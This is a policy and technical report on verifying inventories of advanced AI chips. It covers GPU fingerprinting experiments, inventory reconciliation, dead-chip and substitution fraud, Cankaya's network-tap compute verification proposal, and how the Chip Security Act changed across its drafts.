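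The pattern of speeds across a GPU's many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), is much more distinctive than the chip's overall speed, which thousands of other chips will roughly match. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed how long each SM took to fetch data from the chip's shared cache. Two L40s had almost the same average, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. Even after correcting for that gap, the times for corresponding SMs typically differed by about 12 cycles, while repeated measurements of one SM varied by less than a hundredth of a cycle.

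The paper reports that the two L40s could be told apart every time. It tentatively attributes the pattern partly to manufacturing variation and partly to which SMs are disabled, since the L40 uses only 142 of the 144 in its design. However, the two GPUs were in different machines with different drivers, which may also have contributed.

### Earlier work on tracking web users

GPU fingerprinting grew out of research on online privacy. A web page can time a task on a visitor's GPU, so a website could recognise a returning visitor who has deleted all cookies.

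Tomer Laor, Yossi Oren and colleagues tested 88 devices in the laboratory for *DRAWNAPART* (2022). With ten identical PCs containing Nvidia GTX 1650 cards, their best method identified the right PC 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 23 PCs with the same Intel graphics, the best result was 63.7%. The PCs in each group came from one order, ran the same system software and sat in the same temperature-controlled laboratory. When the team swapped the hard drives of two PCs, the method still recognised each PC, which suggests that it was responding to the GPU.

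Later methods made parts of the GPU compete with each other. *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) had many small tasks race for a shared lock and recorded which task got it and when. On six identical PCs, this was 16 times faster than the older method and up to 1.5 times as accurate. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) used a similar race and picked the right device out of 500 with 70% accuracy. That is worrying for privacy, but a test that is wrong 30% of the time isn't reliable enough for an inspector to accuse an owner of fraud.

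Some fingerprints identify only a GPU's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny rounding differences in calculations, which are the same for every GPU of one model. This would expose an old chip in a newer model's case, but a spare of the right model would pass.

### How Tee and Happel's method works

Tee and Happel improved on the race that Hohentanner and colleagues used. The GPU's SMs all try to read a shared counter and raise it by one, so the number each SM reads shows its place in the order of arrival. That order varies between GPUs, and the numbers from many rounds make up the fingerprint.

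A random number called a *seed* determines which thread (a single stream of instructions) in each SM takes part in the race and how long that thread waits before accessing the counter. A different seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. This stops an owner from replaying an old answer, as the random number does in a key check.

Enrolment takes place before the chip is sold. Someone trustworthy runs the race with many secret seeds, several times for each, and stores the results. To check the chip later, the verifier sends one of the unused seeds and compares the new fingerprint, *a*, with a stored one, *b*, by adding up the differences between their entries:

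distance = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*aₙ* − *bₙ*|

A small distance suggests that both came from the same chip.

The verifier can use only seeds whose answers are already recorded, so frequent checks require a long enrolment. Daily checks for five years would use 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, measuring each chip before sale would take nearly 12 hours. An inspector who expects to test a chip a few times in its life needs only a few minutes of enrolment.

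### The experiment on 24 GPUs

Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200s, rented through the cloud provider vast.ai. They ran each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the enrolment record and the other two as later checks, and combined the results over the possible ways of splitting the ten runs.

They matched each check to the closest enrolment record with the same seed. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Most of the noise came from occasional runs that looked unlike others from the same GPU. When they took two runs and used the one that matched a record more closely, they identified the right GPU every time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%), which is the "up to 100%" in the paper's abstract. They also ran 8 GPUs with 16 seeds each and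 confirmed that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

This is a good result for a first attempt, especially since the comparison is simple arithmetic with no machine learning. But all 480 runs add up to only about 23 minutes of measurement. Rented GPUs may also differ in their cooling, drivers or clock settings, and some of the accuracy may come from recognising those. The hard-drive experiment suggests testing this by moving the GPUs between servers and checking whether each GPU keeps its fingerprint.

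### False matches and false rejections

Picking the closest record always matches a chip to an enrolled one, even if the chip itself was never enrolled. An inspector who has asked for chip 4,217 needs a yes-or-no answer, so she has to accept the chip only if its distance from that record is below a set threshold. Tee and Happel did not set such a threshold.

A test that uses a threshold can accept the wrong chip (a *false match*) or reject the right one (a *false rejection*). A stricter threshold causes fewer false matches but more false rejections. Taking the better of two runs has the opposite effect, because it gives both an honest owner and a cheat a second chance.

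If a single run of the test wrongly rejects 1.2% of genuine chips, an inspector who tests 20 genuine chips has about a 21% chance of rejecting at least one. She should rerun the test before accusing anyone.

An inspector could compare each chip with every record in the registry instead of using a threshold, but only if all chips were enrolled with the same seeds. A spare would then usually match its own record best, which would reveal the substitution. However, the first owner to receive a seed could pass it on to the others, who could save their chips' answers to it. The registry could instead give each chip its own secret seeds, but the inspector would then have only one chip's record to compare with and would need a threshold.

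### How many chips the owner can choose from

Let *e* be the probability that a particular wrong chip passes as the one the inspector wants. An owner with *M* other chips of the same model can look for one that happens to resemble the missing chip. If the chips' chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one of them would pass is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*M*

| False-match probability *e* | 3 spares | 100 chips | 10,000 chips |
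|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 1% |

If a test wrongly accepts one chip in 10,000, an owner with three spares is unlikely to have a lookalike for a missing chip, but an owner with 10,000 chips has a 63% chance of having one. The owner would still have to find the lookalike, and could do so by measuring the original chip before removing it and comparing it with the rest. A chip that matches under the owner's seeds might not match under the inspector's, so the inspector should use several seeds. Even then, chips with very similar hardware may resemble each other under all of them.

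Passing the inspection is also harder for an owner who is missing several chips. If the inspector asks for three of them, the owner needs a lookalike for each. With a 63% chance of having each lookalike, the chance of having all three is about 25%.

The experiment on 24 GPUs provides little information about *e*. If each comparison between different chips has probability *e* of a false match, then *k* independent comparisons produce no false matches with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*k*. A test with no false matches therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that *e* is below about 3/*k*.

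The 24 GPUs form 276 pairs. Even if every pair counts as an independent comparison, the perfect score with two runs is compatible with an *e* of about 1.1%. At that rate, an owner with 100 chips would have about a 66% chance of having a lookalike, and an owner with 10,000 would almost certainly have one. The true rate may be thousands of times lower, but the experiment is too small to show that.

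To show that *e* is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million comparisons without a false match. Comparing every pair among about 2,450 GPUs would supply that many, and Nvidia could manage that number of GPUs. But pairs that share a chip are not fully independent, because a chip with a very typical fingerprint might resemble many others. Tee and Happel expect that telling more GPUs apart will take more fingerprints from each one.

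### Heat, age and repair

A fingerprint has to stay recognisable for years. Tee and Happel have yet to show that theirs survives transport, restarts and changes in temperature. If it doesn't, they suggest enrolling each chip under a range of conditions or correcting for the changes.

Other work on heat is somewhat encouraging. Alpay and Başaran ran an L40 at full load for an hour, and the average time for each SM hardly changed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a typical variation of 0.09 cycles across 358 full-load measurements in a six-hour test of an RTX 5090. Finer details are less stable. Alpay and Başaran trained a program on an idle L40 to recognise which SM it was running on. Its accuracy under load was only 8.5%, but rose to 91.4% after retraining on data from a busy chip. An inspector should therefore bring the chip to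 the state it was in when it was enrolled.

Six hours is a very short time in the life of a data-centre GPU. Transistors slow down slightly with use, probably not all at the same rate, so the pattern may drift. The inspector could update the record each time a chip passes, but if she updates it too readily, she may accept a substitute that is only roughly similar.

Driver and firmware updates could change the order in which the SMs reach the counter, even if the hardware has not changed. This is easier to handle than ageing, because the inspector can bring the version used at enrolment and run it herself, provided the chip still accepts it.

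Fingerprints have an advantage over serial numbers in repairs, because the silicon stays the same when a technician moves it to a new board. A fingerprint should therefore help confirm an owner's account of a repair, though someone would have to test whether the new board affects the fingerprint. The registry should always check a "repaired" chip against the old record before enrolling it again, because the owner could present a different chip.

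### Who holds the answers

Unlike public keys, the fingerprints and unused seeds have to stay secret, because an owner who knew the seeds could record the real chip's answers before sending it away. The manufacturer is best placed to record the fingerprints, but it has the same conflict of interest as with keys, so an independent body should choose the seeds and keep the results.

The millions of GPUs already in use left the factory without anyone recording their fingerprints. An inspector could record a chip's fingerprint on her first visit, but she would have only the owner's word and the chip's key as evidence of which chip it was. If a spare had already replaced a missing chip, she would record the spare's fingerprint as the missing chip's. Inspectors would still be able to detect later swaps. They would also catch a unit that an owner lends from one site to another, because they would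 find the same fingerprint at both.

### Running the test on the owner's machine

The owner's computer runs the race and reports the numbers, so the owner can alter the program to report anything. This matters little if the owner can't work out the right numbers without the chip. Tee and Happel acknowledge that this condition is hard to meet. An owner may have a GPU for months before moving it, long enough to study its numbers and try to build a model that predicts them.

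It is hard to judge how well such a model would work, because Tee and Happel developed the race largely by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of how the GPU works. They call for repeated attempts to break the race, ideally with the manufacturer's help. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting functions and keeping some secret, so that the owner can't prepare for all of them.

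The latency map that Alpay and Alpay use has no secret seed, so a dishonest owner could record it once and send it again. Their study also compares GPUs of different models, which are easier to tell apart than two of the same model.

Timing is a further problem when the verifier is far away. Tee and Happel want to combine the fingerprint with a delay-based location check, but the chip's response includes a race that lasts 2.9 seconds. The 37-millisecond round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai is only about 1.3% of that. An owner could hide the whole delay by making the race run slightly faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed. A much shorter race would make the delay harder to hide.

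A fingerprint check also can't detect a dummy that forwards the seed to the real chip in the next hall, so the inspector still has to disconnect the server, as she would when checking a key. *CPU-Auth* (2026) judges fingerprints to be inherently less secure than dedicated security hardware, but cheaper and easier to deploy widely. It therefore makes sense to use them alongside keys, so that a device with a stolen key would also have to imitate the fingerprint of the chip the key came from.

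### Marks on the package

Reading an electronic fingerprint requires a working, powered chip, which is inconvenient in a warehouse. Researchers have also identified chips by the microscopic texture of their packages.

*Chip-Surface Based Visual Authentication* (2024) used images from flatbed scanners and phone cameras. Its best method, which analyses how light reflects off the surface in a video, had an equal error rate of 0.0008. At the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common, each occurs 8 times in 10,000. If the owner could choose among 100 chips, the chance that at least one would falsely match is about 8%. With 10,000 chips, it is over 99.9%. The inspector could reduce these chances by setting a stricter threshold, but would then reject more genuine chips.

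A forger might try to make a new package with the same texture. Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb found in *COUNTERFOIL* that even someone who stole the exact mould used for a package would have limited success in reproducing its texture. To test how well their method works on worn chips, they put chips in a rock tumbler with polishing grit, which is rougher treatment than most GPUs will get.

These results may not carry over to AI chips. A data-centre GPU often has bare silicon or a metal lid on top instead of moulded plastic, and a heat sink covers it. The inspector would have to remove the heat sink and clean off the thermal paste, which could scratch the surface. *BumpPrint* (2026) uses sound waves to image the tiny solder joints inside the package instead of the surface. This requires a specialised microscope, so it suits a laboratory better than a warehouse visit.

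The best time to photograph a package is just before someone fits the heat sink at the factory. An inspector could later open a few servers in storage and compare the chips with their photographs, without having to power or cool the servers.

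## Reconciling the count of chips across a whole facility

Keys, fingerprints and photographs help an inspector recognise only the chips she is shown. If an owner has 1,100 governed chips, declares 1,000 and keeps the other 100 in a locked room, she won't find those 100 by testing all the declared chips.

An inspector can notice decoy or spare chips only if she knows, from a source the owner doesn't control, how many chips the owner should have. Reconciliation compares that number with a count of all the chips in the building.

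### The balance

The expected number comes from simple bookkeeping:

opening stock + receipts − transfers out − verified scrap = expected stock

The opening stock is the number of chips inspectors confirmed at the previous count. Receipts are chips that arrived since then. Transfers out are chips that went to other sites or owners, and verified scrap is dead chips that an independent witness saw destroyed. If the count is below the expected stock, chips are missing, and if it is above, chips have come in without a record.

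An owner can write books that always balance, so each line needs a second source. Here is an invented example for a large site:

| Line | Owner's books | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 96,000 | 96,000 at the inspectors' last count |
| Receipts | + 6,000 | + 6,100 in the sellers' reports |
| Transfers out | − 1,550 | − 1,550 confirmed by the receiving sites |
| Scrap | − 450 | − 430 received by the recycler |
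| Expected stock | 100,000 | 100,120 |

An inspector's count of 100,000 chips can match the owner's records even if the sellers delivered 100 more chips than the owner recorded and 20 chips that the owner wrote off never reached the recycler. Testing every chip the inspector counted would not reveal either discrepancy.

Some gaps have innocent causes. If a shipment left the seller on 30 December and reached the owner on 3 January, their records will disagree at the end of the year. The sellers and the owner need to use the same closing date and list any chips in transit on that date.

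The inspector should also run the balance separately for each model of chip. Otherwise, an owner could make up for 100 missing B200s with 100 much older GPUs. If the records list identifiers as well as totals, she can see which chips are missing and ask about each one.

Chips can be counted exactly, so at an honest and well-run site the count should match the records. At a plant that handles uranium powder, the measured amount never matches the records exactly, because scales have errors and some of the powder sticks to the pipes. But a decoy adds as much to the chip count as a real chip does, so the inspector still has to test a sample of what she counts.

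### Reports that American rules have asked for

American export law has come fairly close to requiring this kind of balance. Under the validated end-user (VEU) programme, BIS vets a company in advance, and suppliers can then ship it certain controlled goods without a separate licence. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centres in certain countries.

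According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), approved data centres had to report to BIS twice a year on their current inventory of items received under the programme, including when each item arrived and who received it. Companies that re-exported chips to them also had to report twice a year, giving the quantity and value of the goods, the buyer's name and address, and any intermediaries. BIS could therefore compare two reports of the same delivery.

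These reports cover the receipts and the current stock. To complete the balance, BIS would also need records of transfers and proof of scrap. In a later version of the programme, BIS covered some transfers by requiring companies with a "universal" authorisation to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. The owner still compiles the inventory, so somebody has to visit and count the chips.

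It is unclear which of these duties still apply. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in January 2025, split the data-centre programme into universal and national authorisations, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the scheme, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found it still in the regulations more than a year later. The copy of the regulations in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* also still included the split programme in late August 2026.

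A new rule then took effect on 19 November 2026. It rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The data-centre programme is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so it may have survived in its 2024 form, but the BIS (2026) announcement of the new rule doesn't mention the programme.

The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and BIS could make inventory reports a condition of those licences too. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report the sale. These sales reports would give BIS a figure for chips received that doesn't come from the buyer.

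### Dead chips

Scrapped chips are the easiest entry in the count for an owner to falsify. At the yearly replacement rate of 0.45% that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 a year, or roughly nine a week. At each replacement, the owner could write off a working chip as scrap, then sell it or keep it as an unrecorded spare.

If an inspector expects 450 failures a year, the actual total will usually fall between about 410 and 490 through chance alone. An owner who added 100 false failures would stand out, but one who added 20 would not.

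That assumes she knows the true failure rate. The 0.45% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from a study of only 1,056 GPUs, with fewer than five replacements a year, and it may not hold for newer models. If an owner claimed that 0.9% of its GPUs failed each year, she would struggle to disprove it. The extra 450 chips would be worth about $20 million at $45,000 each.

Owners also have some discretion over what counts as a dead chip. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of errors on the Delta computing system, covers faults in GPU hardware, memory and the links between GPUs. A restart or repair can fix some faults of these kinds, so an owner might honestly report a chip as failed in March and have it running again in June.

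Examining the dead chips themselves is much safer. The owner could keep them in a sealed cage until an inspector or an approved recycler collects them. Nine a week is few enough for an inspector to examine them all. If she samples them instead, and 50 of the year's 450 write-offs are false, examining 27 gives her about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 50.

An inspector who is handed a dead GPU still has to confirm which chip it is. A dead GPU usually can't sign a challenge or run a fingerprint test, so she has to rely on labels and board numbers, and a dummy could pass. An owner might hand in a counterfeit, or somebody else's broken GPU, under the number of a working chip. Opening the package would expose a counterfeit with a plastic die. Somebody else's GPU has a real die, so she would need a record of the original, such as a factory photograph of its package, to tell that it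 is the wrong one.

Warranty claims can help reconcile the count. If the manufacturer replaces a failed GPU, it receives the old one and can check it against its production records. The owner's balance then shows a transfer out and a receipt, and both also appear in the manufacturer's books. If a failed chip is not returned to the manufacturer, the inspector should watch someone destroy the die, because a repair shop might otherwise revive it.

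### Keeping everything still during the count

A site with 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 12,500 servers. If one team checks a server every minute, the count takes 208 hours. Ten teams could finish in about 21 hours, or three working days.

In three days, staff could move 100 already-counted servers to a hall the teams had not yet reached. With new labels, those servers would hide the absence of 800 GPUs. The inspector therefore needs to set a time after which no server may leave its hall, and seal the doors of each hall once a team has counted it. New deliveries wait in a separate room and go into the next period's books.

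Technicians still have to make repairs during the freeze. A site that replaces 450 GPUs a year would expect about four replacements during a three-day count, so the inspector could allow each one and have the technician hand her the old GPU. The freeze would be much more disruptive at a site still installing thousands of servers, where it would be better to delay the count until installation paused.

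Signed replies from the running GPUs can shorten the freeze, because only the units in storage or under repair then need a slow count by hand.

### Counting linked sites together

An owner with several sites can lend chips from one to another, just as nuclear fuel can be borrowed between facilities, so the inspector should close the books at every site at the same time. This also simplifies the arithmetic, because transfers between sites cancel out in the combined balance and only purchases, sales and scrap change the company's total.

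Suppose site A records sending 200 GPUs to site B, and B records receiving 180. Each site's count may match its own books, but the combined stock is 20 short. An inspector covering both sites would then ask the haulier for a delivery receipt. If A and B had different inspectors who never compared records, nobody would look for the missing 20 GPUs.

A company-wide total isn't enough if the rule restricts where chips can be located. A company could have the right number of chips overall and still have 500 in a country where they aren't allowed. The inspector needs to reconcile the count for each site as well as for the whole company.

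BIS has begun to add sites together for another purpose. The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. This threshold applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked facilities that can share work and operate as a whole.

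That definition suits a rule about computing power, but for counting chips, the inspector should group sites by whether hardware could be moved temporarily between them. Two data centres with the same owner belong in one count, along with the owner's warehouses, even if no network links the data centres.

### Checking the total against the electricity meter

An eight-GPU server draws about 10 kW under heavy load. If an owner claims to have 2,000 of these servers in use, they should draw about 20 MW, not counting cooling. If a meter on the servers' power supply shows 15 MW, about 500 of them may be idle, missing or fake.

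To rule out idle servers, the inspector can ask the owner to run a heavy computation on all 2,000 at once while she reads her own power meter. She should also check the results of the computation, because an electric heater can draw 10 kW too.

Power use can also reveal undeclared equipment. If the owner has declared only 1,000 servers but the building's computers draw 20 MW, the building probably contains more than the owner declared.

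These checks find only large gaps. If the inspector can predict the power draw of a 20 MW site to within 5%, her estimate could be off by 1 MW, which is the draw of 100 servers holding 800 GPUs. The 120 chips in the earlier example would be far too few to notice.

A stored server draws no power, whether it is real or a dummy. If the 2,107 servers that Super Micro's auditors recorded were all in a warehouse, an electricity meter would have been little use for checking them. It could only have disproved a claim that they were running.

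Baker and colleagues propose finer measurements of power, temperature and electromagnetic signals, mainly to find undeclared work on declared chips. Such work might show up as unexpectedly high power use or as declared jobs that run too slowly. One sensor per chip would give the smallest errors but could mean making and installing millions of devices. A sensor on each rack would be cheaper but less precise, though in a chip count it would at least show the inspector which rack to open.

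### Monitoring the work instead of the chips

All the checks so far try to establish which chips an owner has. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that mostly avoids this question. The paper is a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The system is meant for an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, in which neither side trusts chips the other has made, even after inspecting them.

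The verifier checks what a data centre computes instead of asking each chip who it is:

1. Guards, cameras and sensors monitor the building. They track who goes in or out and which devices those people touch, and they watch for radio or sound signals that could carry data past the monitors.
2. The owner arranges the AI chips in groups of a few hundred, called pods. Data can enter or leave a pod only through cables fitted with *network taps*, which are devices that read the passing traffic.
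3. The tap computes *hashes* of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, but doesn't reveal what the data is. The verifier receives the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching data into a small group of isolated computers inside the data centre.
5. Those computers confirm that the data matches the hashes, repeat the computation and check whether it followed the rules. The owner, the verifier and a third party each supply some of the computers, which release a short result only if they all agree.

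The verifier can repeat a computation exactly only if the owner has recorded the chip model, the AI model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. The verifier can use fast but untrusted chips for the repeat, as long as they are not given the owner's claimed result, which a compromised chip could copy.

Random checks work as they do for a registry, so a small sample can be enough even at a very large data centre. According to Cankaya, repeating about 3,000 randomly chosen computations gives a 95% chance of catching an owner who breaks the rules in 0.1% of all computations.

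### What happens to substitution inside the fence

In a monitored pod, the identity of each chip hardly matters. An owner gains little by replacing a tampered chip with a spare, because the verifier never relied on the tampered chip's integrity. The chip's results have to pass through the tap, and the verifier can have other computers repeat the work. Relaying identity checks to a chip elsewhere is pointless too, because nobody asks the chip to identify itself, and the relayed messages would also have to pass through the tap. Nor can the owner hide tampering just before an inspection, since the monitoring is continuous.

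Dummies remain a problem if someone removed the real chips before the guards arrived. The taps would record less work from the affected pod, but the owner could say that some chips were idle. Cankaya suggests comparing the work a pod does with what its hardware should be able to do. A pod with 400 declared chips that never does more than 350 chips' worth of work would justify a visit. The verifier should also count and test every chip on the day the taps are installed, to establish how many real chips are there at the start.

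An owner might try to substitute the monitoring equipment instead of the chips. With 400 chips per pod, a site with 100,000 chips would have 250 pods, so the verifier might have to protect several hundred taps instead of 100,000 GPUs. Cankaya wants inspectors to examine random samples of this equipment and check who made it. The splitter that copies light from one fibre into two can be just fused glass, which an inspector can check with a microscope. The taps contain electronics and are harder to check, but a fake one would have to produce hashes that still matched the owner's data when the verifier asked for that data months later.

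The fence doesn't have to stop every signal. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than blocking them completely. At one kilobit per second, an owner could smuggle out about 11 megabytes a day, so copying a one-terabyte AI model would take about 250 years. But 11 megabytes is also about 11 million characters of plain text, so the limit would do much more to stop someone from removing a secretly trained model than from asking it questions.

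### Counting chips by their memory

One optional part of Cankaya's design, the memory challenge, could help with an ordinary count too. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable positions and times the replies. If the machine has less memory than it should, it has to fetch some pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer.

Reading local memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes about 1 to 2 microseconds. A timing device attached directly to the server's network connection might distinguish the two. It might therefore expose a dummy that relays its answers from the next hall, which a distant server can't detect by timing a signature. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this method over a network.

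If the verifier filled the memory in every server at a site at the same time, no GPU's memory could count twice, even if the owner had changed all the labels. The total would show roughly how much working memory was at the site. A dummy could contain cheap ordinary memory, so the servers would also have to complete a heavy computation as evidence that the memory belonged to GPUs. Filling a pod's fast memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours.

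### How close the system is to working

Cankaya wants a system that states could install on existing chips within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Much of the technology already exists. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, and Oxford researchers have designed one in which processors from mutually distrustful parties check each other's hashes.

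The taps should remove any messages hidden in the timing or formatting of traffic, but nobody has yet built a suitable device with fixed circuits for this. It is also unclear how to install and power the taps without giving either side a chance to interfere.

Honest mistakes would also be a problem. If a repeated computation gives a different answer, the owner may have cheated, or a stray particle may have flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya argues that the two sides need to measure how often such errors happen and agree in advance how to investigate them. A chip count needs a similar agreement, because without one any clerical error could lead to an accusation of cheating.

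The system would be excessive for most export controls. A company with a few hundred GPUs in Malaysia is unlikely to accept foreign guards, and BIS mainly wants to know whether the GPUs are still there. The system makes more sense for a few very large data centres under a treaty.

### Chips outside the fence

Taps only provide information about the data centres where they are installed. If an owner moved 10,000 chips to a secret building before monitoring began, every hash from the declared site could still be correct and every repeated computation could still match. Guards would make it harder to remove more chips, but they wouldn't find the ones already moved.

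Baker and colleagues, who wrote before Cankaya's draft, treat hidden chips as a separate problem that any complete system has to solve. They point out that a cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat. If inspectors have a 99% chance of catching cheating at a declared site but only a 10% chance of finding a secret one, a sensible cheat will build a secret site, where the checks on declared sites don't apply.

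Their first answer is to track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, by checking the locations and owners of random samples. This extends the balance from one site to the whole world, but the tracking has to be very accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If 1% of them were missing from the records, nearly 40,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for several large secret clusters. Chips delivered before tracking began are harder to account for, because someone would have to reconstruct where they went.

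The second approach is to make hidden chips useless. A chip or server could be built to stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue, so a hidden one would soon stop even if nobody ever found it. But this mechanism would have to withstand tampering by an owner with years of physical access, and none that can do so exists yet. It would also let whoever grants permission shut down another country's data centres. To avoid that, Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner's chips could grant permission while the verifier only monitors the requests.

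The third relies on the people involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Any of them might report a violation, give inconsistent answers in an interview or talk to a foreign intelligence agency. A government could limit this risk by using a small, closely watched team, which would be more practical if AI systems did more of the engineering.

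Satellite images, including infrared ones, and suppliers' records of specialised equipment could point to suspicious buildings. Inspectors could also visit declared data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. Baker and colleagues regard these methods as supplements, because an owner could build underground or underwater, or spread the chips over many small sites. But building somewhere unusual requires more contractors, any of whom might reveal the site.

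Baker and colleagues are concerned with operations that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so a treaty of the kind they describe could tolerate small losses but would have to stop them from adding up. At the site with 100,000 GPUs, 450 false write-offs a year would give the owner 2,250 unrecorded chips after five years. A company with ten such sites would have that many in six months.

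## What the Chip Security Act would require

BIS can already require some exporters and data centres to report their inventories, mostly as a condition of a licence or special authorisation. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, to require some kind of check on advanced data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a House version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment became public. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's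 *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

In June, Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to one is a good way to get it into law. Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip bills to it as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

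Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Bloomberg reported at the time that Congress could release the full defence package as soon as that week, and its wording may differ from Huizenga's June text. Faisal describes the measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests exporters may still be able to comply through inventories.

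### How the bill changed

Cotton's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August 2025 kept this requirement but extended the deadline to a year.

The March 2026 version dropped that requirement. Its main clauses, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require each chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Huizenga's June text defines such a destination as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names.

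| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exporters' chips need | Location verification | Reliable verification of illegal diversion | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory within 180 days | Mandatory within 1 year | Commerce may require them |
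| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Mandatory within 2 more years | Optional | Optional |

The June text gives Commerce much more control over its own obligations. The department could waive any requirement if it found, among other things, that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Commerce would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. If the bill became law in December 2026, those deadlines would fall around July, September and December 2027.

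The main requirement seems to apply only to chips exported or transferred after the rule takes effect. The millions of GPUs already abroad would probably be exempt until somebody resold or moved them. However, a separate clause would let Commerce verify the owner and location of chips exported earlier.

### Four kinds of mechanism

The original definition covered any physical, software, firmware or hardware security mechanism. Huizenga keeps those words and adds examples:

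- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the user's approved destination
- periodic statements from a company that it can account for all its chips
- location checks in which a chip replies to a trusted server
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

In the bill, "attestations" are company statements, unrelated to the signed answers a chip produces. An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable could make one. The American company or its subsidiary must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A cloud provider running its own data centre abroad could reasonably certify this, but a server maker that has sold its servers could hardly do so. The wording is unclear about what a reliable foreign company would have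 to certify.

Commerce would choose which mechanisms to accept and could set different rules for different regions and companies. An exporter could rely on inventories alone only if Commerce allowed it. For example, it might accept inventories alone from a well-known cloud company but require a reseller in Malaysia to combine audits with location checks.

### Whether an inventory would have caught the fraud

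Suppose Commerce did accept inventories alone. A server maker sells 2,000 servers to a customer in Southeast Asia and sends a team once a year to count them. The team compares the labels with the sales records, finds 2,000 matching servers and files a report.

Super Micro's August 2025 audit, which recorded 2,107 servers, was much like this. Auditors doing the same work under the Act would have recorded the same number, and the company could have presented it as evidence of compliance.

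The bill doesn't specify how auditors must conduct an inventory. They could test randomly chosen servers and compare the identities stored inside with an independent record, or they could count boxes. The first method would catch replicas and most spares, but counting boxes would catch neither.

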